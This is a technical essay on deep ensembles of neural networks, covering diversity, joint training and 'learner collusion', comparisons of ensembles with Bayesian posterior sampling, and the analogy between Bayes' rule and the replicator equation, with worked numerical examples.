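When networks predict a quantity instead of a label, an exact formula gives the benefit of disagreement. Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, credit it to a 1994 paper by Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby. Let f_m be the prediction of member m, f̄ the average prediction and y the true value. Each member's error splits into two parts:

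f_m − y = (f_m − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is 2(f̄ − y) times the average of f_m − f̄, and that average is zero because deviations from a mean cancel. Rearranging the rest gives

(f̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (f_m − y)² − (1/M) Σ (f_m − f̄)².

The ensemble's squared error equals the mean squared error of its members minus the variance of their predictions. Suppose three members predict 4, 6 and 8 and the truth is 5. Their squared errors are 1, 1 and 9, with a mean of 3.67. Their average prediction is 6, so the variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or 2.67. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 3.67 − 2.67 = 1. The earlier result for the Brier score is the same identity applied to probabilities.

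More spread lowers the ensemble's error only if the members' mean squared error rises by less than the spread does. If the predictions change to 2, 6 and 10, both rise by 8, the spread from 2.67 to 10.67 and the mean squared error from 3.67 to 11.67. The average is still 6, so the ensemble's error is still 1.

### Training the members together

*Joint training* trains all the networks at once to minimise the loss of their averaged prediction, which is the prediction engineers use. Jeffares and colleagues compared it with the usual separate training on ImageNet, with eight architectures and ensembles of three to ten networks. Joint training was less accurate every time, by between 4.2 and 13.6 percentage points. With five ResNet-18 networks, accuracy was 68.10% after separate training and 62.74% after joint training.

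This is surprising because joint training optimises what the test measures. Jeffares and colleagues propose an explanation using an example in which three networks predict 2, 6 and 10 and the target is 5. Under separate training, each network's gradient moves its own prediction toward 5. Under joint training, the squared error depends only on the average prediction, which is 6. Nothing corrects the first network for being far too low or the third for being far too high, because their errors offset each other.

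More generally, adding an offset c_m to each member's prediction, with offsets that sum to zero, leaves the average and therefore the joint loss unchanged, but the members' mean error and their apparent diversity rise by the same amount. Jeffares and colleagues call this *learner collusion*. It can happen without intent because the joint loss doesn't penalize errors that cancel across members.

They tested the explanation with a loss that moves gradually from one method to the other:

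L_β = mean member loss − β × diversity.

Diversity here means the mean member loss minus the ensemble's loss. Members train separately when β is 0 and jointly when it is 1. Above 1, the loss has no lower limit because larger offsets can keep reducing it.

The main tests used small networks on tables of data, with tasks such as predicting temperatures or the age of abalone. Collusion should produce far more diversity than the task requires, and it did. Diversity stayed low for most values of β but rose sharply as β approached 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error.

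Much of that diversity was also artificial. Jeffares and colleagues calculated each network's average offset from the ensemble's predictions and subtracted this constant from the network's output. The correction left every ensemble prediction unchanged but typically removed about half the diversity at β = 1. Offsets that vary between inputs could account for more of it, but this test would not detect them.

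Finally, networks whose errors offset one another should depend on one another. Jeffares and colleagues removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random after training. The error rose sharply for ensembles trained with β near 1 and hardly changed for the others.

Errors that cancel on the training examples may not cancel on new ones. In line with this, the gap between training and test loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was larger after joint training. But collusion doesn't always hurt. On one regression task, predicting measures of Facebook posts' performance, diversity rose steeply while test error hardly changed. Intermediate values of β were often harmless, and for one small image network they gave the lowest test loss.

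Joint training differs from all four arrangements described at the start. The members influence one another during training, but nobody copies them, removes them or changes their shares of the average. They can therefore come to depend on one another's errors without being selected. Separate training avoids this because no network's gradient depends on another's output.

### Why more diversity can hurt good classifiers

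When networks predict a quantity, one member's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. There is less room for this when they predict probabilities, which can't exceed 1. If every member gives the true label a probability near 1, none can rise enough to offset a drop in another. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* that this is why pushing good classifiers to disagree usually makes the ensemble perform worse.

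Suppose four networks each give the true label a probability of 0.98. The ensemble's NLL is 0.02 and the diversity is zero. The networks can disagree much about this label only if at least one becomes less confident or wrong. If one network's probability falls to 0.5, the members' mean NLL rises to 0.188. Disagreement makes the ensemble's NLL about 0.038 lower than that mean, but at 0.151 it is still more than seven times its original value.

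Extra disagreement can help on inputs that the networks would otherwise get wrong, but a training method could not limit it to those inputs without some way to identify mistakes in advance. Large networks are confident and correct on most images, so most of the extra disagreement does harm.

Abe and colleagues tested this by training 574 ensembles on four image datasets, with three networks per ensemble on ImageNet and four on the others. They changed the training loss to encourage or discourage diversity, using four measures of it. One of these measures gives the same loss that Jeffares and colleagues used, so joint training is an extreme case of encouraging diversity. The table compares the results with standard training.

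| Change in training | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage diversity | 73% of 86 ensembles improved | 61% of 134 ensembles got worse, and 29% showed no significant change |
| Discourage diversity | 56% of 82 ensembles got worse, and 4% improved | 74% of 149 ensembles did about as well or better |

On ImageNet, three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.49% with standard training, 71.37% with slight discouragement, 71.10% with moderate encouragement and 70.16% with strong encouragement.

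Abe and colleagues also found that most of the images with increased disagreement were ones a standard ensemble would have labelled correctly. The same was true for small networks, but they are unsure or wrong more often, so disagreement can help them more.

Two further predictions of this explanation held up. Encouraging diversity helped large networks that predict quantities, whose errors can cancel in either direction, and it did less harm to classifiers trained with a loss that discourages extreme probabilities. It is less clear why discouraging diversity does so little damage to large networks. Abe and colleagues suggest that it may have an effect similar to making each network larger, but they did not test this.

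Combining different architectures can add diversity without making any member worse. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 ensembles of four from already trained networks. Among ensembles whose members were equally good on average, those with mixed architectures did slightly better. But the best ensembles overall usually contained the strongest networks, which made nearly identical predictions. In contrast, the best random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, were the most diverse.

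A network's own score looks like a better guide to its value in an ensemble in these results than in Fredsgaard and Schmidt's early-stopping experiment. But Abe and colleagues compared architectures of very different quality, while Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared stopping points for the same architecture. Choosing members by score makes sense when the candidates differ a lot, but it is less reliable when they differ only in their random start.

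### Do larger models become more alike?

Abe and colleagues expected diversity to keep shrinking as networks improve, and work on language models gives this some support. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared models that differed only in their seed in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The researchers measured the difference between two models' probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

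After an initial uniform phase in training, language models with different seeds quickly became more alike, then quickly moved apart, and then slowly became more alike again. Larger models went through this last stage faster, and the smaller ones never completed it. The models agreed sooner and more reliably on common tokens and on function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rare tokens and content words. An ensemble of language models would therefore probably gain most on rarer words, which each model has seen less often.

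Growing agreement is not proof of growing accuracy, since models trained on the same text can also converge on a shared error.

Members of large-model ensembles don't always start training separately, either. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses largely published models and groups its ensembles by how closely their members are related. In one group, the Pythia models differ only in their seed. Another group allows larger differences, such as those between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models, but the members of some of its ensembles share early training. So two models with different training recipes may have a common ancestor, as the branches in Lion and colleagues' experiment did.

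Separate seeds still help language models of moderate size. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, for models with 300 million weights, randomizing either the initial weights or the data order alone gave most of the benefit of ensembling. Data order helped somewhat more, whereas Fort and colleagues found that initial weights mattered more for image networks. The language-model tests measured the ensemble's loss, while Fort and colleagues measured disagreement, and the experiments differ in too many other ways to identify why the results differ.

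In the same tests, the members differed little in quality. Across five models trained with different initial weights and data orders, the standard deviation of the loss was about 0.008. A difference of that size changes the typical probability of the correct next token by less than 1%. Copying the best-scoring model in place of others would therefore select among nearly equal scores, and it would lose some of the differences in prediction that make averaging useful.

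## Comparing an ensemble with samples from the Bayesian posterior

Researchers often describe the members of a deep ensemble as samples from the *posterior*, the distribution over networks that Bayes' rule gives from a prior and the training data. The posterior favours networks that fit the data well, so better-fitting kinds of network would be more common among true samples from it. But nobody selects the members of an ensemble. Each kind of network appears as often as training reaches it, which can be very different from its frequency under the posterior.

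### From an integral to an average of M networks

A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior* p(θ), a probability distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data D. Bayes' rule then gives

p(θ|D) ∝ p(D|θ) p(θ),

where p(D|θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the training answers. Bayesian model averaging uses these posterior probabilities as the networks' shares, so its prediction for a new input x is

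p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network, because it runs over every setting of thousands or millions of weights. But if we could draw M networks from the posterior, the average of their predictions, (1/M) Σ p(y|x, θ_m), would approach the integral as M grew. The average counts every network equally because the more probable kinds of network are already drawn more often.

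The formula for that average is the same as the deep ensemble's. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, set out the assumptions that connect the two. Suppose engineers train each member with weight decay, so that it minimises

−log p(D|θ) + (λ/2)|θ|².

Up to a constant, the second term is minus the logarithm of a bell-curve prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ for each weight. The whole loss is then minus the logarithm of the posterior density, again up to a constant, and a fully trained network sits at a local peak of the posterior. Now replace the posterior with M equal point masses, one at each trained network:

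q(θ) = (1/M) Σ δ(θ − θ_m).

Here δ stands for a unit of probability concentrated at a single point. Replacing p(θ|D) with q in the integral gives exactly the ensemble's average. Hoffmann and Elster call this replacement crude. Their derivation shows what approximation an ensemble makes, but not whether the approximation is good.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as non-Bayesian. Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued in 2020 that it approximates the Bayesian average better than many methods with "Bayesian" in their names. Both descriptions are still in use. Gillis and Trappenberg call the method non-Bayesian, while *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which tests such methods on pulse signals from optical sensors, says each member can be thought of as a posterior sample.

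### Why modes are not samples

Suppose the posterior has two modes. One holds 0.9 of the probability, and its networks give a certain answer a probability of 0.9. The other holds 0.1, and its networks give that answer 0.3. The Bayesian average is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.

If training from a random start reaches each mode half the time, a large ensemble will predict 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. Adding members only brings the prediction closer to 0.60. As McAfee and Barnes point out, an ensemble doesn't converge to the true posterior even at infinite size. (It doesn't follow that 0.84 is the better forecast, since the posterior also depends on the prior and on the choice of network.)

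*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) treats an ensemble as an estimate of the posterior that captures the differences between distant modes of comparable posterior mass. The two modes in the example do not have comparable mass. If their masses had been equal, the ensemble would have estimated the posterior correctly.

Giving members with a lower loss a larger share wouldn't reliably fix the problem. A member's loss measures the height of its peak, but the probability in a mode also depends on the mode's volume, which can matter much more in many dimensions. If a network has 1,000 weights and two modes have equally high peaks and the same shape, except that one is 1% wider in every direction, the wider mode has 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, times the volume and therefore about 21,000 times the probability.

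Ensemble members are also in the wrong place within each mode. If a posterior has a single mode, shaped like a bell curve in 1,000 dimensions, there is so little volume near the peak that samples almost never land there, even though the density is highest there. The log density at a typical sample is about 500 lower than at the peak (half the number of dimensions). Training moves the weights towards the peak, so even with only one mode it would return a network quite unlike a typical sample. A posterior sample usually fits the training data less well than a trained network does.

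### Sampling the posterior at great expense

It is hard to tell from examples how much these differences matter in practice. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to measure this by sampling the posterior as accurately as they could and comparing the resulting predictions with those of a deep ensemble.

Their method was *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC), which treats the network's weights as the position of a particle on a landscape. The height of the landscape is minus the logarithm of the posterior density, so the networks with the highest density lie at the bottoms of valleys. The program pushes the particle in a random direction and simulates its slide in small steps. The push can carry the particle up the sides of a valley, whereas gradient descent would settle at the bottom.

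After a fixed time, the program stops the particle and adds its height and its energy of motion to get a total energy E. A perfect simulation would leave E unchanged. The program accepts the new position with probability

min(1, exp(E_old − E_new)),

which corrects for the errors of taking finite steps. If it rejects the new position, it records the old one again. Then it gives the particle another random push. Over an unlimited time, the recorded positions are distributed as the posterior.

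Every step needs the gradient over the whole training set. One sample for a ResNet-20 network on CIFAR-10 took 70,248 steps and roughly an hour on a cluster of 512 specialised chips. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains of samples from different random starts. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain, because the chain might not yet have converged, and kept the next 240, for a total of 720 networks. The computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 25,000 for their deep ensemble of 50 networks.

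They left out the random alterations that engineers usually make to training images, such as flips and crops, because it is unclear how Bayes' rule should account for them. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the ensemble is not quite the kind engineers normally build.

### How close the ensemble came

Izmailov and colleagues used two measures of similarity. *Agreement* is the share of test images for which two methods have the same most probable answer. *Total variation* compares all the probabilities. For one image it is

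½ Σ_j |p_j − q_j|,

where p_j and q_j are the probabilities that the two methods give to answer j, and the reported figure is the average over images. If one method gives a cat 0.8 and a dog 0.2, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the methods agree on "cat" but have a total variation of 0.2.

The table compares each method with HMC, the reference. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two, so it indicates how closely the HMC chains agree with each other. The distorted images are from CIFAR-10-C, and the results for them are averaged over all types and strengths of distortion.

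| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.334 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% | 0.214 |
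| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% | 0.245 |

*SGLD*, or stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, is a sampler that needs less compute. It adds random noise to ordinary training steps and saves networks along the way. Its samples are biased because it estimates gradients from small batches of data and skips the accept-or-reject step. The version of *variational inference* in the table fits a separate bell curve to each weight around one trained solution, then averages the predictions of 50 networks drawn from those curves.

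The deep ensemble was closer to HMC than variational inference was, on both measures and both sets of images. It was about as close as SGLD, with slightly worse total variation and slightly better agreement on the distorted images. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that people should be more hesitant to call deep ensembles a non-Bayesian alternative, since some accepted Bayesian methods are worse approximations. That seems fair, although the ensemble compares well partly because those methods are poor. Of the samplers they tried that need less computation than HMC, the best was a variant of SGLD with momentum and a cyclical step size. It did better than the ensemble on both measures, with 92.7% agreement and a total variation of 0.099 on ordinary images.

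High agreement also comes partly from accuracy. Two classifiers that are each right on nearly 90% of images must agree on most of them, whatever distribution their weights come from. The ensemble had 50 members, ten times the usual number, so the figures may overstate how closely an ensemble of five would match the posterior.

HMC's averaged predictions were more accurate than the deep ensemble's and had a better NLL on CIFAR-10, the harder CIFAR-100, and a set of film reviews. HMC was also somewhat better at giving lower confidence to unfamiliar images. Given a random image of a house number and a random CIFAR-10 image, HMC was less confident about the house number 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the ensemble. With CIFAR-100 images in place of house numbers, the figures were 85.7% for HMC and 85.3% for the ensemble.

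On CIFAR-10, however, the deep ensemble and variational inference were the best calibrated, while HMC tended to be underconfident. A closer match to the posterior would therefore have made the ensemble's calibration worse in this test. So the calibration gain that made ensembles popular can't simply result from their resemblance to the posterior.

### The sampled posterior on distorted images

On the distorted images, HMC's accuracy was 70.9%, six points below the deep ensemble's and no better than a single network's. Yet researchers often recommend Bayesian methods for data that differ from the training set, reasoning that averaging over many plausible networks should make predictions more reliable.

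To look for an explanation, Izmailov and colleagues trained a smaller network on handwritten digits and added random noise to the test images. At one noise level, a normally trained network classified nearly 60% of the images correctly, while an individual HMC sample classified only about 20% correctly. As the bell-curve example suggests, the samples fit the training data less closely than trained networks do. Averaging the samples made up for their individual weakness on clean images but not on noisy ones.

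To test this, they changed the *temperature* T of the posterior by raising its density to the power 1/T and rescaling. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. At T = 0.001 the density is raised to the power 1,000, which moves nearly all the probability close to the highest peaks, where trained networks are. HMC at this temperature was about as robust to noise as normal training. They expected the same for CIFAR-10 but did not check it with the larger network.

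If this explanation is right, ensembles do better on distorted images because each member is at or near a peak of the posterior, which also makes the members poor samples from it. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that good performance on corrupted data may be a sign that an approximate Bayesian method approximates the posterior badly.

### Did the chains cover the whole posterior?

All these comparisons assume that HMC's samples represent the posterior. No test can guarantee this, because a chain could miss a region that holds most of the probability and show no sign of it. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge this. They compared the spread of predicted probabilities within one chain with the spread across all three. For 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews, the spread within a single chain was almost as large as the spread across all three.

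Most of the weights passed the same test, but some failed badly enough to show that the chains were sampling from different regions of weight space. This matters because the regions apparently contained networks with different mixtures of predictions. The chains disagreed with each other on about 6% of ordinary test images and 14% of distorted ones. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, note that Mrinank Sharma and others questioned in 2023 whether the chains had fully explored the posterior. The figures in the table are therefore best read as distances from a very good sampler, which may differ from distances to the posterior itself.

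Fort and colleagues had found little variety within one training run. Samples from a single HMC chain, however, made diverse predictions, even though a chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated modes. With the same amount of computation, two or three chains did only slightly better than one. Izmailov and colleagues inferred that the posterior contains connected regions whose networks behave quite differently, and that HMC can travel through them. Ordinary training may need separate starts because it stops at the first good solution it finds.

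### When the members really are samples

Training from random starts gives exact posterior samples if the model is linear in its weights, the starting weights are drawn from the prior, and training fits noiseless data exactly, without weight decay.

One example is a model with two weights, a and b, that predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂. Each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the only training example is x₁ = x₂ = 1 with the answer 2. This training example fixes a + b at 2 but gives no information about a − b, so the difference has the same distribution in the posterior as in the prior. The posterior for a has mean 1 and variance ½.

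Gradient descent gives the same result. Both weights have the same gradient, so each step changes them by the same amount and their difference stays fixed. A member that starts at (1.5, −0.5) has a sum of 1, so training adds 0.5 to each weight and ends at (2, 0). In general, a finishes at 1 + (a₀ − b₀)/2, where a₀ and b₀ are the starting weights. Over random starts, this has mean 1 and variance ½, the same as under the posterior. The members therefore disagree about a new input such as (1, 0) as much as posterior samples do, because each keeps the difference between its starting weights, which the data do not determine.

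With a little weight decay, however, the loss has only one minimum, very close to (1, 1), and every member ends up there if training runs long enough. The ensemble then shows no uncertainty about a. Hoffmann and Elster relied on weight decay to identify each trained network with a peak of the posterior, but in this example it also stops the members from being samples from the posterior.

### Anchors, kernels and repulsion

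*Anchored ensembles* change the penalty to avoid this collapse. Each member is given its own set of weights θ₀, drawn from the prior, and its penalty is proportional to |θ − θ₀|² instead of |θ|². The penalty still discourages large changes, but it pulls each member toward a different θ₀.

When measurements are noisy, anchoring alone gives the ensemble too little spread, even in a linear model. Suppose there is one weight, with prior mean 0 and variance 1, and one measurement of it, 2, with noise of variance 1. The posterior has mean 1 and variance ½. A member with anchor θ₀, drawn from the prior, minimises (2 − θ)² + (θ − θ₀)², so its weight is (2 + θ₀)/2. Across members, the mean is correctly 1, but the variance is only ¼. If each member also adds independent noise of variance 1 to the measurement before training, the variance rises to ½ and the members are exact posterior samples.

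Deep networks aren't linear in their weights, so none of these guarantees applies to them directly. Extremely wide networks are nearly linear in their weights during training, because each weight needs to move only slightly. The *neural tangent kernel*, a function that measures how a training step on one input affects the output for another, describes how such networks learn. But the functions that ordinary random weights produce at the start don't follow the prior needed for the trained networks to be samples from the posterior. The kernel-corrected version of an ensemble adds a fixed random function to each member to supply the missing variation. Experiments have to show how well this correction works for networks of ordinary width.

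*Repulsive ensembles* take another approach and let the members influence one another. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, train them with an update that approximates

∇ log p(θ_m|D) − ∇ log q(θ_m),

where q is the density of the ensemble's own members near θ_m, estimated from how close together they are. The first term moves a member toward a better fit, and the second moves it away from crowded areas. When the members are already distributed as the posterior, q equals p, the two terms cancel, and the distribution stops changing. This balance is missing from the methods that Abe and colleagues tested, which simply rewarded disagreement by some chosen amount.

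Repelling the weights may have little effect, since two networks with distant weights can make identical predictions. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tried repelling members with similar predictions. On a small regression problem, the results were closer to those of HMC, while an ordinary ensemble underestimated the uncertainty in the gaps between training points. On real tasks, they report competitive accuracy and better uncertainty estimates. However, convergence to the posterior is guaranteed only in an idealised limit, and five networks provide little information about a density in a space of a million dimensions.

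*A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) puts ordinary ensembles, interacting ensembles and variational inference into one theory. The search for the best single network has many local minima. The paper reformulates it as a search for the best probability distribution over networks, which is a convex problem, and proves that certain interacting ensembles converge to its unique solution.

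McAfee and Barnes, summarising both of these papers, write that even ensembles with proofs of convergence don't beat plain ones. They suggest that deep networks may have so many good modes that independent starts already find enough variety. An ensemble of five or ten is unlikely to put two members in the same mode, so repulsion has little to correct.

### Adding the missing width

A point mass ignores the width of a mode, so restoring that width might help. Hoffmann and Elster proposed replacing each point with a narrow Gaussian, which barely changes the average prediction but increases the estimated uncertainty. Jordahn and colleagues tested the idea more widely, on two datasets of photographs, one of film-review sentences and one of molecules.

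They trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture and grouped them into ensembles of up to 20. They compared plain ensembles with ensembles that added one of three kinds of spread around each member's weights. *SWAG* continues training at a constant step size and fits a bell curve to the weights it passes through. The *Laplace approximation*, which they applied only to the last layer, fits a bell curve to the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. The third method starts from the Laplace curve and reshapes it to match the posterior more closely. They also included *SWA*, which uses the centre of SWAG's curve without the spread.

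The table gives each method's average rank by NLL across the datasets, where 1 would mean that it always came first of the five.

| Method | 1 network | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| SWA (no spread) | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Reshaped Laplace | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

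Adding spread clearly helped a single network. By 10 members, however, the plain ensemble ranked first and the other method without spread came second. Ranks don't show the size of the differences, and some versions with spread stayed marginally ahead on the molecules. With 10 or 20 members, spread still slightly improved the detection of unfamiliar data, but it worsened the NLL on familiar data.

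Jordahn and colleagues found that drawing more networks from each bell curve made no difference, but narrowing the curves nearly always improved the ensembles of image classifiers. One likely reason is that they had tuned the width to suit each network on its own, which can make the ensemble underconfident, just as calibrating the members separately can. The bell curves are also rough approximations of the posterior, so the result doesn't show that the posterior's true width would be harmful.

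*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) reaches a similar practical conclusion for a newer kind of model. Engineers train a prior-data fitted network on a huge number of artificial datasets drawn from a prior. Given a new table of data, the network then outputs an approximate Bayesian prediction without further training. The network's weights are still uncertain, and an ensemble can average over that uncertainty. The study compared plain ensembles with ensembles in which a sampler started from each member and explored nearby weights. The plain ensemble achieved most of the attainable gain with the same amount of computation at prediction time, and it required no sampler settings.

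On tables with 1,000 rows, an ensemble of networks of one size roughly matched a single network of the next size up, which fits Abe and colleagues' view that a better single network can achieve the same gain. But in ensembles of eight full-sized networks, the gap between the ensemble and its average member persisted through successive stages of training even as all the members improved, so better members don't always reduce the gain from averaging.

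On the two sets of photographs, Jordahn and colleagues also let an algorithm choose each member's share of the average to give the best predictions on held-out data. The shares it chose were almost exactly equal. In an ensemble of 20, where an equal share is 5%, the evenness they report would mean that shares typically differ from 5% by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

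## One small population averaged, reweighted and copied

Bayes' rule updates the weights of competing models with the same equation biologists use for natural selection. Bayesian reweighting therefore resembles selection more closely than an equal-weight ensemble does, but it doesn't copy models and can't create new ones. Four models of a coin are enough to show this.

### Four models of a coin

Each model gives heads a fixed probability of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2 and doesn't learn from the tosses. The coin lands heads every time, so none of the models describes it correctly, but those that give heads a higher probability come closer.

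Equal averaging predicts heads with probability (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2)/4 = 0.5. It still predicts 0.5 after a thousand heads, because the shares don't depend on how the models perform.

Bayesian model averaging also starts by giving each model a share of one quarter. After a toss, it multiplies each model's share by the probability the model gave the result, then divides by the total so the shares again add up to one. After the first heads, the products are 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, which add up to 0.5. The new shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the prediction for the next toss is 0.6.

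| Heads so far | Share of 0.8 model | Share of 0.6 model | Share of 0.4 model | Share of 0.2 model | Prediction | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.500 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.600 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 53.3% | 30% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 0.667 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 78.8% | 18.7% | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.752 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 94.6% | 5.3% | 0.1% | under 0.001% | 0.789 | 1.1 |

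The *effective number* of models is 1/Σw², where w is each model's share. Four equal shares give 4, and one model with the entire share gives 1. After ten heads there are still four models, but the average behaves almost as if there were one.

Over those ten tosses, the total NLL is 6.93 for the equal average, 3.56 for the Bayesian average and 2.23 for the best model. Because the Bayesian average starts with equal weight on each of the four models, its total cannot exceed the best model's by more than log 4, or 1.39, however long the run.

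The gain from each update follows a simple formula. If p̄ is the current prediction, the next one is Σ w p²/p̄. Subtracting p̄ leaves

gain = (Σ w p² − p̄²)/p̄ = variance/mean.

For the first update, this is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. In *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, Frank (2012) derives the same expression for a biological population, where selection raises mean fitness by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness.

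The equal average's Brier score is better than its average member's by the same variance, here 0.05, and this benefit is just as large on the thousandth toss. Reweighting, however, reduces the variance to 0.04 after one toss and to about 0.002 after ten, so each update gains less than the one before.

### Bayes' rule as a replicator equation

The replicator equation gives the share of type i in the next generation as

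x_i′ = x_i f_i / f̄,

where x_i is its present share, f_i its fitness and f̄ the population's mean fitness. Bayes' rule for a hypothesis H_i and evidence E is

P(H_i|E) = P(H_i) P(E|H_i) / P(E).

Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matches Bayes' rule to the replicator equation term by term. The prior corresponds to the present population, the probability of the evidence under a hypothesis corresponds to fitness, and the posterior corresponds to the next generation. P(E), the average of those probabilities weighted by the prior, corresponds to mean fitness.

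Suppose a population has 25 organisms of each of four types. Each organism leaves 8, 6, 4 or 2 offspring, depending on its type, and then dies. The next generation has 200, 150, 100 and 50 organisms of the four types. Their shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the same as after the first toss.

Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently found the same correspondence and described updating as natural selection "without variation, in a fluctuating environment". "Without variation" means that no mutation adds new types, although the starting population does vary. The environment fluctuates because fitness depends on the latest observation. If the coin landed tails, the four fitnesses would be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, in the reverse order.

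In the same terms, an equal-weight ensemble is a population in which every type has the same fitness, whatever its score.

Equal weights are correct, however, for true posterior samples, because the data have already determined how often each model appears. If an engineer drew many models at random from the shares after the first toss and then weighted them by how well they predicted that toss, the toss would count twice and the prediction would rise from 0.6 to 0.667. But the members of a deep ensemble generally aren't true posterior samples.

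Frank wrote in 2012 that the correspondence provides "little more than a match of labels" and hasn't contributed much to the understanding of selection, though he left open whether someone could develop it usefully. He prefers a link with information theory. In the coin example, the models' average NLL, weighted by their shares, falls from 0.815 to 0.587 after the first update. The drop of 0.228 measures how far the shares moved, because it equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old shares to the new ones plus the divergence in the opposite direction.

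The complaint is fair for biology, but the analogy has been of some use in statistics. Shalizi reports that it led to his theorems on where the posterior settles when every hypothesis is wrong. Matching labels is also enough to establish whether a rule changes shares according to performance, which equal averaging does not do.

### Selecting one model or combining several

Now suppose the coin is fair. The equal average of 0.5 is exactly right, although none of the four models predicts 0.5. Bayesian reweighting soon moves the average away from 0.5.

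Suppose 100 tosses give 55 heads and 45 tails, which is ordinary for a fair coin. Each head multiplies the ratio of the 0.6 model's share to the 0.4 model's by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. With ten more heads than tails, the ratio is about 58 to 1. The other two models have almost no share left, and the prediction is 0.597. A later run of tails could move it to nearly 0.4. The error adds only about 0.02 to the expected NLL per toss, but more data doesn't remove it.

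Minka (2002) explains why in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*. Bayesian model averaging assumes that exactly one of the models produced all the data. The shares express uncertainty about which one it was, which normally shrinks as data accumulate. Minka calls this "soft model selection". *Model combination* allows the truth to be a mixture of the models. For example, if someone picked one of the four models at random before each toss and used its probability of heads, the overall chance of heads would be 0.5, as the equal average predicts.

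Minka was answering a study by Pedro Domingos, who had found that Bayesian model averaging did worst of several methods on a set of benchmarks and suggested that it might be flawed. Minka's counterexample uses three overlapping circles. A point belongs to the first class if it lies inside at least two circles and to the second otherwise. Each circle is a model that puts the points inside it in the first class, so a majority vote of the three models classifies every point correctly.

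The circles are not placed quite symmetrically, and one fits the data slightly better than the other two. As the training set grows, Bayesian averaging gradually moves all the weight to that circle and so becomes less accurate. Minka points out that this would happen eventually even if two models had error rates of 20% and 19.99%.

His remedy still uses Bayes' rule, but each hypothesis is now a possible set of shares for the three circles, and the posterior settles on equal shares. For the fair coin, the same approach would settle on mixtures that predict 0.5. Many sets of shares make that prediction, so we can't tell them apart from the tosses.

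Lakshminarayanan and colleagues drew on this argument when they wrote that ensembles can be expected to do better if the true model is not among the candidates. This condition isn't enough, because the true model is also missing for the coin that always lands heads, and there reweighting does far better than equal averaging. The fair coin's probability of 0.5 lies between the models' probabilities, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. But no set of shares can give a prediction above 0.8, and the coin that always lands heads has a probability of 1, which is higher than any of the models' probabilities.

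Bayes' rule also doesn't give a model more weight for making errors that cancel those of other models, because each model's share depends only on how well it has predicted the data, relative to the others' total. Shalizi recommends giving more weight to models that are mostly right but make different mistakes. A model's gain would then depend on which other models were in the population, which biologists call *frequency-dependent* fitness. Harper notes that the replicator equation allows this, and that ordinary Bayesian updating is the special case without it.

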